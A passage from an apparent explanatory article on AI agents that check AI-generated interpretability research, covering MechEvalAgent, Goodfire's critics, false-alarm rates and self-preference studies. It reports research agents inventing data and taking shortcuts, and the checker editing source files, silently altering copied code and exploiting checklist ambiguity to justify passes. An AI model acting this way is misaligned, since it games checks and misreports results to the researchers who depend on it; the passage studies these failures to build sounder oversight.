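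It also raised many false alarms. Given the code and logs, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. At these rates, about 72% of its flags are correct when half of the projects are faulty, but only about 22% would be correct if one project in ten were faulty.

A checker that sees only the report may also be influenced by its writing style. According to *LLM-REVal* (2025), language models that review papers tend to overrate papers written by language models, partly because the reviewers prefer certain features of the language.

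Running the code adds evidence but can't replace reading it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, audited 96 projects produced by an automated research system and found that 33 reproduced their reported numbers. In eight of those 33, the code was inconsistent with the report. A checker that only compared numbers would have passed all eight, but their own system, which also reads the code, caught seven.

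### Goodfire's three critics

Goodfire uses critic agents to counter the optimism its researchers saw in their research agents. One critic reviews a finished experiment and points out errors, flaws in the method and other limitations.

Another check monitors an experiment as it runs and intervenes when the agent tries to take a shortcut. It uses Claude Code's hooks, which let developers run their own programs at set points in a session. Catching a shortcut early matters because an agent that invents missing data may base the rest of its analysis on the invented data.

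The third critic is a copilot that a researcher can chat with about another model's session. It can run on a model from a different family, which may have different strengths. In Goodfire's example, GPT-5 read the transcripts of a Claude Code session and found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written.

The GPT-5 example shows that a critic can catch a real error, but a useful critic must also avoid flagging sound experiments. Goodfire's post does not report how often any of these critics catch errors or wrongly flag sound experiments.

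### How MechEvalAgent checks a project

Bai and colleagues did measure their checker's accuracy. MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and splits a checklist of yes-or-no questions among several agents.

To check coherence, agents compare the plan, code, recorded results and conclusions with one another and with the original instructions. For example, they assess whether the tests confirm the proposed function of every component in the circuit. They do this without running code.

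To test reproducibility, one agent checks whether each block of the project's code runs, computes what the project describes, avoids repeating earlier work and serves the goal. Another agent then tries to reproduce the results from the plan and the code. It has no access to the report, because if it read that a circuit had a faithfulness of 87%, it might copy that figure or work backwards from it.

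A separate agent compares this replication with the original report. The results must agree to within 5% and lead to the same conclusions. The replication must also contain no information from outside the project, since that might mean the replicating agent relied on memory.

The 5% limit helped expose the acronym project that had used only 20 examples, but it is crude because it ignores how noisy a result is. If the original faithfulness was −4.2%, the rerun must land between about −4.4% and −4.0%, and a sound experiment could easily miss that range by chance.

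To check generalisability, an agent tests the finding on a new model and new data. If the project proposes a new method, the agent also tests that method on a similar task.

### How well it agrees with people

Three of the paper's authors served as the human experts. They used the same checklist and also reran the projects. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of the answers. It usually took less than 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one, while the experts took 2.2 hours on average.

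Some of this agreement would occur by chance, because most answers were passes. If the checker and the experts each passed 76% of the items at random, they would agree

0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 64%

of the time. An agreement of 80% is better than that, but it leaves many disagreements about which items fail.

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of the checker. One saw only the final report, and the other saw the whole project but couldn't run code. Their agreement with the experts averaged about 45%, below the chance level above, because they failed far too many items. They did so partly because some questions, such as whether the results stay stable over several runs, are nearly impossible to answer without running code.

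The version that couldn't run code also skipped the coherence questions, since the full checker doesn't run code for those either. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a checker needs to run code to judge reproducibility, but it doesn't test whether running code helps catch overclaiming. The checker could catch the "strongly supports" conclusion about the failed IOI circuit by comparing the report with the recorded result.

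The human experts found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and added 51 that the experts had missed, which makes 138 different problems. Biologists use the overlap between two counts of animals to estimate how many both counts missed, and the same method gives a total here of

(87 × 118) / 67 ≈ 153,

where 118 is the number MechEvalAgent found. About 15 problems would then have escaped both. This estimate assumes that every reported problem is real and that the two sides missed problems independently. The true number is probably higher, because both used the same checklist and could easily have overlooked the same subtle faults.

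The count of 51 extra problems also calls for caution, because the paper's appendix gives averages that add up to 4.57 per project, or 137 in all, and doesn't explain the difference. The difference may come from combining all three of the checker's runs.

Each project also had only one human judge, an author of the paper, so there is no way to tell how often two experts would have agreed. The experts gave the checker's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system.

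Human judges can also be wrong. In one project, the judge criticised the research agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but MechEvalAgent found the reason in the code, which switched models only if the first one failed to load.

Tan, one of the developers, said in his 2025 talk that nobody yet knew how to evaluate such a checker. One way would be to add known faults, such as a patch at the wrong token, to correct circuit reports. An experimenter could then count how many faults the checker finds and how many correct reports it rejects, without treating a human judge's verdicts as ground truth.

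### The checker's own errors

In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. If a project's code patches the wrong token and MechEvalAgent corrects the position before running it, the corrected code may work, but the reported result came from the faulty version.

Bai and colleagues responded by restricting the checker's file access and by tracking changes with version control. These safeguards are stronger than another instruction because they don't depend on the agent following instructions.

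The checker also played down negative evidence when the checklist didn't specify how to treat a failure. Bai and colleagues describe a general reluctance to give negative feedback, which led the checker to use ambiguities in the checklist to justify a pass. Stricter prompts nearly eliminated both this problem and the edits to source files. The rule that one failure in three runs counts as a failure also counteracts leniency, but it produces more false alarms.

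A third error is harder to prevent by locking files. The checker was supposed to copy the project's code and run it unchanged, but it sometimes ran only certain functions or silently changed the copy. The original file stays intact, so a search for edits to it would find nothing. A simple program could compare the code the checker ran with the original and reject the result if they differ.

The checker was also sometimes too harsh. Under its instructions, code that corrects an earlier mistake is not redundant, yet the checker sometimes marked such code as redundant, even when its explanation included the fact that the code fixed an error. Its answers to the question about redundancy matched the experts' only 30% to 40% of the time. The paper gives no rates for the other errors, so it is unclear how often they would affect a verdict.

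### When checker and investigator share a model

MechEvalAgent's replication uses the same model as the investigation, in a new session. The model may be too lenient towards its own work or miss the same errors in both roles.

Using a new session should make the critic less lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate software patches and used tests to establish which patches were correct. In a fresh conversation, the ratings separated correct from incorrect patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. This fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own earlier message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. Simply telling the model that it had written the patch made little difference.

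A critic should start from the files in a new conversation. Having the investigator review its own report in the same conversation is a weaker check, even if it is prompted to be critical.

A model may still have some preference for its own work in a new session. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that harmful self-preference persists on tasks that the model gets wrong, where a check matters most. But *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements of self-preference did not separate it from cases where a strong model preferred its own answers because they were better.

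A new session doesn't remove blind spots that come from training. If an investigator lets its memory of the published IOI circuit override its results, the replicating agent may do the same, and the two will agree. The ban on outside information helps only if the verifying agent can recognise a remembered claim.

However, a model can apparently recognise a fault that it commits itself if someone asks about that fault directly. All 20 of the agent's reports lacked error bars, and MechEvalAgent flagged every one because error bars are on its checklist. The checker is more likely to miss a shared fault that is not on the checklist.

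A different model might notice some of these errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and technical writing, most likely produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer.

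This evidence is also weak because many of the same-model records lack the raw output. Song excluded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. The work is a single-author preprint, and none of the material concerned circuits.

Models from different companies also make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Agreement between two strong models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

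### What re-execution can catch

Each kind of check can reveal different faults in a circuit report.

| Fault | Reading the report | Reading the code | Running the code again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion contradicts a number in the report | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| The code contains no ablation, but the report describes one | No | Yes | Only if the checker looks for that step |
| The "validation" only looks up components in a list | No | Yes | No, it runs and passes |
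| Someone typed the result into the code | No | Yes | No, it prints the same number |
| The code produces a different number | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| The result depends on a lucky random seed | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, with new seeds |
| A rival hypothesis predicts the same result | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |

Replicating an experiment from its plan can catch more than running the same file again. If someone has typed the result into the code, an agent that recomputes it will probably get a different number. But replication often requires unreleased details. In the survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% of systems had publicly released code, but only 38% had released random seeds and records of their runs. Without the seed, a checker may be unable to tell whether a small difference comes from chance or a fault.

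A failed re-run can also be the checker's fault. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of machine-learning papers that came with code, data and trained weights, and 12% of those without code. If all these papers were sound, the agent would fail on a sound paper with code 59% of the time. A failure could then be at most

1 / 0.59 ≈ 1.7

times as likely for an unsound paper as for a sound one, so it would raise even odds that a paper is unsound only to 0.63. Some of the papers may really be unsound, and a more capable agent would fail less often on sound ones, so a failure can mean more than this. Shen and colleagues handle the problem by recording some re-runs as "blocked" instead of mismatched. In one project, the file that should have held the model's weights was actually a web page.

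A successful re-run has a more basic limit, because a reproducible experiment can still test the wrong claim. A checker could run HYVE's planned patching test from the spam-word task repeatedly and get the same drop in performance each time, but the claim that the layer gathers features from earlier words would still be false. MechEvalAgent has no question about whether a rival explanation predicts the same result. A checklist could include one, but to answer it the checker would have to think of the rival and often run a new experiment, such as changing the earlier words.
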